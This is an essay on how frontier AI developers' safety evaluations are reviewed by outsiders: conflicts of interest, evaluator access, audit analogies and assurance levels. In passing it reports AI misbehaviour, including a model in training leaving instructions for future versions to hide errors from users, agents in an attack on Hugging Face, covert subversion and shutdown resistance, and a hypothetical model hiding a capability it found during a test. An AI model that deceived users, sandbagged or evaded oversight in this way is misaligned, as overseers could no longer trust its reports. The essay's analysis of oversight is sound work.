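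Excluding everyone who has worked for a developer would remove much of the available expertise, and the remaining reviewers would be easier to mislead. It seems better to have people who have worked for developers review alongside people from other fields. In the invented break-in test, a former AI engineer might notice that the step limit was too low. A hospital statistician who knows nothing about language models could see that a 45% success rate from 200 attempts is too close to the 50% threshold to rule out a true rate above it. Money and job offers create further conflicts of interest, which rules can partly address.

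### How small the field is

METR had 20 employees in March 2024, and CNBC reported that it had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026. Its funding has grown much faster. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a single funding initiative. In August 2026, METR reported around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. By comparison, CNBC reported contributions of $13.6 million for all of 2024, though commitments may take years to arrive as cash.

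Barnes said earlier that METR was short of talent, not money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Even at that salary, $71 million would pay about 140 people for a year, before computers and other costs, and METR would struggle to find that many qualified people.

Other groups are also small. Apollo had three people in its San Francisco office in May 2026 and hoped to have more than ten by the end of the year. Vals AI, which builds tests of industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Governments have more people. The UK's AISI alone had over 100 technical staff in 2025.

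Much of the published work comes from one organisation, METR. Between March and early November 2026, its website listed eight reviews, evaluations and tests of monitoring systems at individual developers, six of them for Anthropic and two for OpenAI. If each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord wanted a team of six, like METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people, but METR lists 25 technical staff. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the developers have discussed stopping evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would help protect trade secrets but make the shortage worse.

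Reviews are thin partly because evaluators are short of staff, but also because they get too little time with the models. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four, NPR reports. According to the standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, and more biologists would not have made up for the missing days.

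### One reviewer or several

A single reviewer that works with several companies can compare them. METR asked similar questions about all four developers in its *Frontier Risk Report*. METR also tested Anthropic's agent-monitoring systems in March and OpenAI's in October, so its staff could bring lessons from one company to the other. Each extra reviewer takes up engineers' time and adds another way secrets could leak.

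The case for several reviewers is that they notice different things. Under OpenAI's November agreements, Apollo will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers, METR will study misbehaviour in one training run, and Goodfire will examine models' internal workings. Dividing the work this way gives wider coverage, but the reviewers won't all be checking the same conclusion. thezvi thinks Goodfire's part resembles contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

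Using three reviewers instead of one can make a serious fault in an evaluation much more or much less likely to come out, depending on who chooses which reviews are published. Suppose each reviewer has a 70% chance of finding the fault. Three reviewers who work independently would all miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), so it will almost certainly come out if the developer has to publish every review. If the developer can choose a single review to publish, it can hide the fault whenever at least one of the three misses it. The chance of that is about 66% (1 − 0.7³), compared with 30% if there is only one reviewer.

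Reviewers also share blind spots if the developer withholds the same records from all of them. If one fault in five is in records that no outsider may read, a reviewer who finds 70% of all faults finds 87.5% of the visible ones. Adding a second, equally good reviewer would reduce the share of faults missed from 30% to about 21%, but showing the first reviewer the hidden records could reduce it to 12.5%. Where outside access is poor, developers should improve it before adding reviewers.

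### Which reviewer for which decision

A separate internal team is the sensible choice for most routine releases, such as a small update to a model far below every threshold. It can start immediately and re-score a sample of transcripts within days, while internal auditors confirm that it saw all the results. Because the developer decides which releases count as routine, an outside evaluator should fully check a few of them each year, chosen at random and without advance notice.

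When a model is near a threshold, the developer has the most to gain from a favourable reading of the results, so an outsider should make the main check. The best candidate is an evaluator already embedded during training, because one who arrives four days before launch has too little time to learn how the harness works. If the danger involves weapons or serious cyberattacks, a government institute should also take part. The evaluator and the institute should write down their verdicts before discussing them, and the board should receive both, even if they disagree.

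After an incident, the investigator should be someone who neither ran the failed test nor supplied it. Two METR employees and a contractor worked with Redwood Research, another nonprofit, on the report into the attack on Hugging Face. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that METR was also investigating Anthropic's incidents. They had the technical skill to interpret what the agents did, but they were there by invitation. When an incident harms people outside the company, a public authority should also investigate, because it can demand records from a developer that prefers not to invite anyone.

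## How are conflicts of interest kept out of the review?

A reviewer who works at a company's invitation has a reason to please the company so that it invites her again. This is a conflict of interest even if it never affects her report, because readers can't tell whether it did. She may not be able to tell either, since the participants in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's research believed their own biased assessments. Professions that depend on outside checks therefore forbid some ties and make reviewers disclose others. They may also ask a reviewer to recuse herself (step aside from a case), replace her after a fixed time, or impose a cooling-off period before anyone moves between the reviewer and the company.

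### The ties that matter

| Tie | Usual remedy | Weakness of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The developer appoints the reviewer | A board committee, a regulator or a lottery makes the choice | A committee may follow management's suggestion, and a lottery needs several qualified reviewers |
| The developer pays | A pooled fund or public money pays, or the reviewer works unpaid | Somebody has to run the fund, and unpaid reviewers need donors |
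| Pay depends on the findings | A ban | The reviewer may still hope for repeat work |
| The reviewer owns shares in the developer | A ban, or a sale before the review | It can miss shares held by relatives and donors |
| The reviewer does other business with the developer | A ban, or a limit on its size | It may exclude the large firms that have the most staff |
| The reviewer used to work there | Recusal from her own former work, or a cooling-off period | It removes people who know the systems, and loyalty may outlast the wait |
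| The reviewer may want a job there | A cooling-off period | It makes reviewing less attractive to skilled people |
| Friends or partners work there | Disclosure and recusal | People may not report the tie, and in a small field many will have one |
| The reviewer needs continued access | A fixed term that the developer can't cut short | The developer can still refuse to renew it |
| The reviewer has taken a public position | Disclosure, or a second reviewer with other views | Readers don't know how far to discount the finding |

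Appointment, payment and access deserve the most attention because they affect every review, while a friendship or a former job affects only some reviewers. A contract can easily ban pay that depends on findings, but the ban doesn't remove the incentive to protect repeat work. Suppose a firm makes $2 million a year from reviewing one developer, whatever it finds, and expects to keep the work for four more years. If a harsh report makes the firm 40 percentage points more likely to lose the client, publishing it costs the firm an expected $3.2 million (0.4 × $8 million).

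Unpaid reviewers can face the same pressure over access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access at Anthropic. SecureBio is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Starting cautiously with a new partner is sensible, but SecureBio could reasonably worry that a severe review would hurt its chances of moving up. Anthropic could reduce that worry by publishing in advance what an evaluator must do to reach a higher tier.

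Disclosure is the easiest remedy and probably the most overrated. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had volunteers estimate the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the volunteers' estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they suggested even higher values, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough. Disclosure still helps a board that can choose another reviewer, but it helps the public much less when there is only one review to read.

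Cooling-off periods have the unusual advantage that developers want them too. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies worry evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. Making evaluators wait a year before joining any developer would protect that information and stop them from negotiating for a job during a review. Developers also propose barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would make the conflict of interest worse, because the evaluator would have no other developer to work with if the first were displeased.

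Personal relationships are harder to regulate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the accounting profession would generally consider an auditor conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing, and argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself by that standard. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but the disclosure covers the organisation as a whole. To judge a particular review, a reader would need to know whether anyone with a close tie to the developer worked on it.

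### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that these rules can change results comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain industrial plants there had to hire private auditors, whom they chose and paid themselves, to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and left one under the old system.

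For the other group, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one. Every auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then back-checked a random sample of the auditors' work by going to the plant and measuring the same pollutant again. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

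Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. The plants they audited also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely emissions vary from plant to plant), and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

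Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, which changed who chose and paid them and whether anyone might check their work. This is the most useful finding for designing AI reviews, because it means the difference did not come from hiring more honest people.

Back-checks can deter false reports without covering every reading. If engineers repeat one reading in five at random and an auditor falsifies ten, the engineers have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of repeating at least one of the falsified readings.

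There are good reasons not to expect an 80% improvement in AI reviews. A second engineer can measure a smokestack's true emission level, but two careful people can disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its users. Back-checks should work well for re-scoring transcripts and less well for overall judgements of risk. Outright falsification was also common in Gujarat, so there was a lot to correct, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators falsify anything. Because the researchers changed the rules all at once, they could not say exactly how much each change contributed. The plants also cut their pollution under a regulator that could punish them, while a developer often faces only embarrassment after a bad review.

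### Financial auditors after Enron

The United States partly reformed financial auditing in the same way. In 2000, the year before it collapsed, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other services. Andersen stood to lose both fees if it offended Enron. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002, after this and other scandals.

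Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a listed company's audit committee, made up of independent directors, appoints the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work. The auditor may not also keep the client's books, design its financial systems or act as its manager, and the committee must approve most other services in advance. The partner who leads the audit must give up that role after five years. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year.

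Under the act, the client still pays the auditor and nobody assigns auditors at random, so part of the Gujarat problem remains. The act does provide for back-checks through the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which it created. The board's inspectors re-examine selected audits, and fees from listed companies and brokers fund its work. Rotation has a limited effect because only the partners change. The firm can keep the same client for decades, and a new partner who finds a serious fault has to embarrass her own colleagues to report it.

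AI developers could copy the appointment rule now. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, could choose who re-scores the transcripts behind an important result, and managers would only have to hand over the transcripts. In the invented break-in test, the re-scorer would then know that the people who wanted 45% had not hired her and could not replace her.

### The Evaluator Forum's conditions

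The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for outside evaluation, has set minimum operating conditions in AEF-1. METR, SecureBio and Transluce are among the early adopters. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 in its report on OpenAI to document the conditions it worked under. Used this way, AEF-1 is mainly a form of disclosure. It lets readers compare the terms of different reviews, but a developer can still offer bad terms.

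AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, asks that AI companies not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, or have other significant business with them. Evaluators should accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings. They should also disclose and reduce their remaining conflicts, and have funding that would continue after an unflattering report. The signatories also want protection against retaliatory lawsuits, which matters to a small nonprofit that could not afford to defend one.

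The letter lacks two of the three Gujarat features. A company could meet every condition in it and still choose its own evaluators, and nobody would have to back-check their work. The letter does call for several evaluators at each company and for freedom to say where they disagree, which could expose a careless review if two of them looked at the same question. It comes closer to the third feature, payment from a pool, because secure funding removes the fear of losing next year's income wherever the money comes from.

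Many signatories have an interest in the rules they propose. Staff of METR, SecureBio, Transluce and Vals AI signed in a personal capacity, and a ban on other significant business would exclude some of those organizations' largest potential competitors. The ban may still be right, since Congress reached a similar conclusion about Enron's auditor, but the signatories' interest is a reason to ask how much business counts as "significant", which the letter doesn't define.

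### Accenture and METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), also dated 18 September, raised the question of conflicts of interest because Anthropic already did a great deal of business with Accenture. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code.

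This seems to clearly fail the Forum's test. American financial rules would also forbid it for an auditor. Those rules let an auditor buy a client's products as an ordinary customer, so using Claude Code might be acceptable, but a joint business would not be.

Anthropic's own test is looser. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the test also rules out financial or operational dependence on that company. Accenture could argue that it passes because it is a huge consulting firm with many other clients. It had also announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025).

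A firm can have a strong interest in a result even if its survival doesn't depend on it. Accenture's consultants sell projects built on Claude, and a finding that Claude is unsafe would make those projects harder to sell. Accenture's partnership with OpenAI makes it less dependent on Anthropic, but also gives it a reason to avoid findings that would put customers off AI in general. Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the evaluation, could limit the problem by not tying its staff's pay and promotion to sales of Claude services. Having a different firm judge the results whenever they affect a release would be better still.

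There is still a case for choosing Accenture. It can assign more people than any nonprofit evaluator, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive and that Accenture will evaluate other developers too. Anthropic has also been open about the weakest part of the arrangement, its funding. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, which would be a large contribution to a pool if one existed. For now the arrangement has none of the Gujarat features, because Anthropic chose the evaluator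 and pays it, and no independent body back-checks its work.

METR does better on payment because it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although developers give it access to their models and free tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering. Those tokens have value and would be hard to replace, since nobody else can supply an unreleased model. Clubic reports that the six METR staff embedded at Anthropic work separately even from colleagues who have other projects with the company. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but the people best placed to notice if the six were growing too sympathetic to the company can't see their work. METR could reduce this risk by rotating one or two of them every few months.

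The weak point in METR's independence is that Anthropic invited it, and Gyges objects that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank can't choose or remove its examiners, and US law makes senior examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have examined.

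### OpenAI's four assessors

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated 13 November, gives unusually full terms. For six weeks from early December 2026, Transluce staff will examine OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce and its staff accept no payment, though OpenAI provides computing power, devices and a temporary workspace. Transluce can take disputes about its conditions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee.

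OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would check people before giving them access to an unreleased model, but OpenAI is poorly placed to judge their conflicts of interest. Its managers may see bias in a researcher who has publicly criticised the company but miss it in one who hopes to work there. The committee could take over the screening for conflicts of interest and leave security to OpenAI. It could also decide whether a reviewer's disclosure is adequate and how long she must wait before joining the company.

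Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write about OpenAI's tests before it knows how much access OpenAI will give it next time, which puts pressure on it to report favourably. A signed agreement for the second assessment, made before the pilot report, would have removed that pressure.

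Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the researchers and chooses which of its staff they may speak to, and that it set different terms for each assessor. The magazine discloses a conflict of its own, as its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The terms still support much of the complaint. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo can interview. A plant in Gujarat would likewise have kept much of its old advantage if it could choose which chimney the auditor measured, even if the state had picked the auditor at random.

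Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, has the least claim to be an independent reviewer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that it will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment. An accounting firm that helped design a client's financial systems could not then audit them, and Goodfire would have a similar conflict if it later judged a model it had helped debug. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its owners may still have a later offer in mind. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it should count as help with development rather than as a check on the models.

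OpenAI chose all four assessors, so none was appointed independently. The arrangements also lack follow-up checks, including on OpenAI's repairs. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer, and OpenAI later said it had patched the faults they found in its working safeguards. CNA reports that the two groups had not verified the patches. They could have done so in a short return visit.

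### Donors with views of their own

Reviewers who aren't paid by the companies they review still need salaries, and relying on donors could replace one bias with another, because people who give money to AI safety groups often have strong opinions about AI. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* lists individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AISI as METR's funders. If many of these donors think AI is dangerous, METR might fear losing their support by repeatedly finding models safe.

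Donor funding can also create a conflict of interest, but donors and developers differ in what they stand to gain. A developer that pays for a review wants a particular answer about a particular model, often by a launch date. A donor who gives money for several years usually cares about the field as a whole and earns nothing if one test comes out at 52% instead of 45%. A donor who is worried about AI would also tend to be biased in the opposite direction from the developer. METR's 2025 agreement that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was low is more convincing because such donors had no obvious reason to want that conclusion. By the same logic, METR's criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 report needs more checking, though readers can examine the arguments themselves.

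David Sacks and other critics suspect a bias in the opposite direction, because METR has ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times. That rule, as stated, would not exclude an investor in Anthropic or an ordinary employee with valuable shares. METR could answer both suspicions by publishing the size of each large donation and whether the donor has a substantial stake in an AI company. It could also limit how much it takes from any one source. If no donor supplied more than a tenth of its budget, METR could risk offending one, although donors who think alike might leave together.

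A shared pool of funding and evaluators would rely less on goodwill. The six companies that signed the White House Accord could pay into a fund according to their revenue, and a body they don't control could keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign them by lottery. Since an embedded evaluator needs months to learn a company's systems, each assignment should last perhaps two years instead of covering one release. The same body could pick one review in five for a second team to re-score. There are so few evaluators that the lottery might have only three or four names, but it would still stop a developer from rewarding a lenient reviewer with more work.

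Developers would object to showing their most valuable secrets to a stranger, and sometimes they would be right. In American trials, a lawyer can ask the judge to remove any number of jurors for a good reason, but can reject only a few without giving one. Developers could have the same rights to reject evaluators, with the body that runs the lottery ruling on their reasons.

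## What information does the reviewer need?

Even a reviewer with no ties to the developer can find only the errors that show up in the records she gets. With the 200 transcripts from the invented break-in test, she can find successes that the program wrongly rejected, but not an earlier run that nobody told her about.

### The records and the errors they expose

The reviewer should start with the exact claim and threshold, preferably in a document dated before the test. "The model scored below 50%" could refer to the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of machines the model broke into at least once. If the 90 successes came from 26 of the 40 machines, the model succeeded in 45% of its attempts but broke into 65% of the machines. A developer that hadn't written down which figure counted could choose one after seeing both.

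The reviewer needs the test plan and a dated record of every change to it, to see whether the changes favoured the result the developer wanted. For example, a developer might plan to test a model on 44 machines, then drop four as too easy after the model breaks into each of them on all five attempts. Dropping them lowers the score from 110 out of 220 attempts (50%) to 90 out of 200 (45%). There can be good reasons to drop easy tasks, but a reason is much more convincing if someone wrote it down before seeing the results.

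The reviewer also needs every run, including those that failed and those the developer excluded. She can't tell from a folder of transcripts whether any are missing, so she needs a second record kept for another purpose, such as a log of computing time. If the log shows 260 attempts and she has 200 transcripts, she can ask about the other 60. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) includes the allocation of computing power in the non-public information that auditors should receive, and checking for missing runs is a good use of it.

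The transcripts should contain the raw chain of thought, because a summary may omit reasoning that affects the score. Suppose the model ended 12 of the failed attempts by reporting that it had found no way in, but its chain of thought shows that it had found one and decided not to use it. If the reviewer counts these attempts as successes because the model evidently had the ability, the score becomes 102 out of 200, or 51%.

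Transcripts show only the grading mistakes that occurred in those runs. The reviewer can use the grader's code to work out which other correct answers the grader would reject and which wrong ones it would accept.

The reviewer needs the exact model version and harness settings to check whether the developer tested what it is about to release. If the developer tested a copy saved three weeks before training ended, and spent those weeks training the model on programming, the 45% result is for a model that no customer will use.

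A list of elicitation attempts, with the score for each, shows whether the developer stopped too early. Suppose the developer doubled the step limit twice and the score rose from 37% to 41% and then to 45%. The score was still rising steadily, so two more doublings might take it past the threshold. If the scores had been 44%, 45% and 45%, the developer would have a much better case for stopping there.

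Earlier checkpoints and training records can reveal that a developer trained its model for the test. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, argues that only such records can show whether a developer trained a model to do well on a shutdown-resistance test. Checkpoints and training records can also reveal behaviour that a test of the finished model might miss. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users.

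The reviewer should read the same unredacted report that the developer's executives read, because part of the argument may depend on a figure that the public can't see. She should also ask to see any internal dissent, such as critical comments on drafts. If an engineer objected that the step limit was too low and her manager overruled her, the final report will probably describe the limit as a routine choice.

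Interviews help the reviewer learn which other records exist. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. The engineer who ran the break-in test might mention the four machines without realising that they were missing from the plan.

A developer short on time could start by giving the reviewer the computing log, the transcripts and the grader's code, which are enough to recompute the score. The reviewer needs the rest to judge whether the score means what the developer claims.

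### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to rely on the company's unverified claims.

At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues considered the best existing practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. In the break-in test, an AAL-1 reviewer could confirm that the 45% follows from the transcripts she received, but she would have to assume that they were complete. AAL-2 requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. A reviewer at that level might check the computing log herself and ask whether employees were already using the model without the safeguards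 that customers would get.

At the higher levels, auditors make fewer assumptions and examine the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks. At AAL-4, they can rule out significant deception by the company. To do that, the reviewer of the break-in test would have to know that the computing log was genuine, so she would presumably need records that the developer's staff could not edit. Brundage and colleagues don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet. They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for developers of frontier models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

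They want auditors to look at the whole company because danger can arise before a model reaches customers. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, began during internal testing, so a review of released models would have missed it. They also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions stop being true. The 45% figure should expire if the developer trains the model further or gives customers a higher step limit.

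Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce co-wrote the paper, and those groups would benefit from demand for deeper audits. But the levels would also constrain them, since an evaluator that worked at AAL-1 could not imply that it had ruled out deception.

### What evaluators got in autumn 2026

By late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced seven arrangements with outside groups, on very different terms.

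| Evaluator and developer | People and time | Access | Main limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams have | No model architecture, customer data or legally privileged material | CNA |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one chapter of the August risk report | Narrow, in the lowest of three tiers | Needs approval to publish | CNA |
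| Accenture (Faculty) at Anthropic | Not settled in September | Comparable to an employee's, as planned | Details still to be agreed | Anthropic |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Relevant code, training data, checkpoints and results of training runs, with reasoning and rewards | Agreed claims, models and periods, and approved staff only | thezvi, UA.News |
| METR at OpenAI | First phase | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the largest reinforcement-learning run | That one run only | thezvi |
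| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI decides on requests for more | Transluce |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers embedded during training | The internal workings of models | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | thezvi |

METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest. An evaluator who can look around the company's systems may find a problem she didn't know to ask about, while Transluce has to ask OpenAI for anything beyond the agreed material. But Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. That should discourage OpenAI from refusing reasonable requests, at least for records that Transluce knows exist.

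METR's assessment at OpenAI is narrow but fairly independent within its limits, because METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments on the training run. The assessment could still miss a problem that appears only in another run or when employees use the finished model. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Ideally, METR had wanted outside experimenters to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

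Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Von Arx complained to NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. This is a handicap because staff often argue about a test on Slack before anyone writes the official account.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and it told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The point about standards is fair, and Anthropic had written much the same in September. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI offered METR less than METR had asked for a month earlier. It also doesn't explain Altman's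 choice of words, since everyone knows roughly what an employee can see.

The pilots may still be enough to answer the questions they cover. Four months is much longer than the few days SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra, and Apollo will have access to training rewards, which outside testers rarely see. The terms fall short of the pledge, but they go well beyond a test of a finished model just before its release.

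### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical point of contact for the two outside groups that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. According to CNBC, he and Balesni say they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators, while OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. NPR reports that the dismissed employees later said they worried the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise".

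Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the messages and the rules. Both accounts could be partly true. If a company's rules treat most details of an incident as sensitive, an employee may break them by giving an evaluator a full answer. It would therefore be useful to ask OpenAI what its rules allowed Korbak to tell the people he was assigned to help.

Whichever account is right, other employees may decide it is safer to say nothing. Suppose five engineers know that the developer left a bad run out of the break-in test, and each has a 30% chance of mentioning it to the reviewer. If they decide independently, there is an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) that she hears about it. If fear for their jobs cuts each engineer's chance of mentioning it to 5%, the chance that she hears about it falls to about 23%.

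Apollo's terms give a nervous employee little protection. According to NPR, if someone OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. thezvi explains that Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Some confirmation is sensible because employees can be mistaken, and Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm a claim. But if only two people knew about a problem, asking OpenAI to confirm it would nearly identify the person who spoke.

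A safe channel would let any employee talk privately to the reviewer about tests, incidents and safeguards. The company would promise in writing not to punish honest answers on those subjects, and would list what remains off limits, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The reviewer could then ask for the relevant record without revealing who told her about it. CNA reports that METR proposed private staff interviews the day before Anthropic announced its access. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could run the channel and hear complaints of retaliation, so employees would not have to complain to the managers involved.

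### Trade secrets and other limits

Anthropic gives two reasons for not publishing everything about its safety work. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. These are good reasons to keep material from the public, but weaker reasons to keep it from an evaluator working on a company laptop. Anthropic itself presents deep access for evaluators as the alternative to publication.

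Giving evaluators access is still risky. Each additional person could leak a secret, by accident or by taking it to a competitor, and a small nonprofit may be easier to steal from than the developer. The theft of METR's key to public models shows that this risk is real. Transcripts from a biological weapons test could also be dangerous, so it makes sense to show them only to specialists who need them.

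The harder cases involve secrets that affect the result. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Model architecture, which Anthropic withholds from METR, is one example. The reviewer doesn't need it to re-score the break-in test. But if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, a safety argument based on reading the chain of thought would be weaker. Instead of asking for the design, METR could ask Anthropic whether it has this effect, but METR would then have to trust the answer.

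Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. This is probably the best way to protect trade secrets, because the team can still use what it learns to judge the result. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* likewise includes a protocol for a secure on-site environment, and Anthropic has given the METR team its own hardware and office space. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to attack their networks. But those outsiders seldom need to understand how to build a leading AI model, so the cases are only partly comparable.

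They also suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse records that are too sensitive to share directly. That would be a much weaker remedy, because the reviewer couldn't compare the summary with the original. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, wrote that the output of the AI agents his team used was often wrong, overconfident or "missing key details", but his team could go back to the source material.

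OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo will find it hard to tell which reason is behind a refusal, since a bad result from a secret training method is both unfavourable and a trade secret. OpenAI could make the promise easier to check by giving Apollo an index of every relevant run and document, including those it withholds, with a reason for each refusal. A member of the Safety and Security Committee could then inspect a few of the withheld items. The index would also reveal some secrets, but far fewer than the documents would.

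### Turning access into evidence

A reviewer with complete access may still learn little, a problem that Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up in its title. Records become evidence when the reviewer uses them to test a claim they could disprove.

One obstacle is the volume of material. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI company, because they would have to keep up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports while designing their own tests. He is right if "audit" means checking everything, but six people can check a few important claims well. Reviewers also need enough time. The three Hugging Face investigators at first had only two days on site, and six in total after OpenAI invited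 them back, which comes to at most 18 person-days.

Apollo's assignment is better defined because it has four claims to test. One is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion (covertly working against their developer's intentions) during internal use. Suppose Apollo reads 1,000 random transcripts, finds no attempt, and has missed none. It can then be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. If employees had run a million sessions, up to about 3,000 could still contain an attempt. The transcripts would support the claim that attempts are uncommon, but not the claim that there were none.

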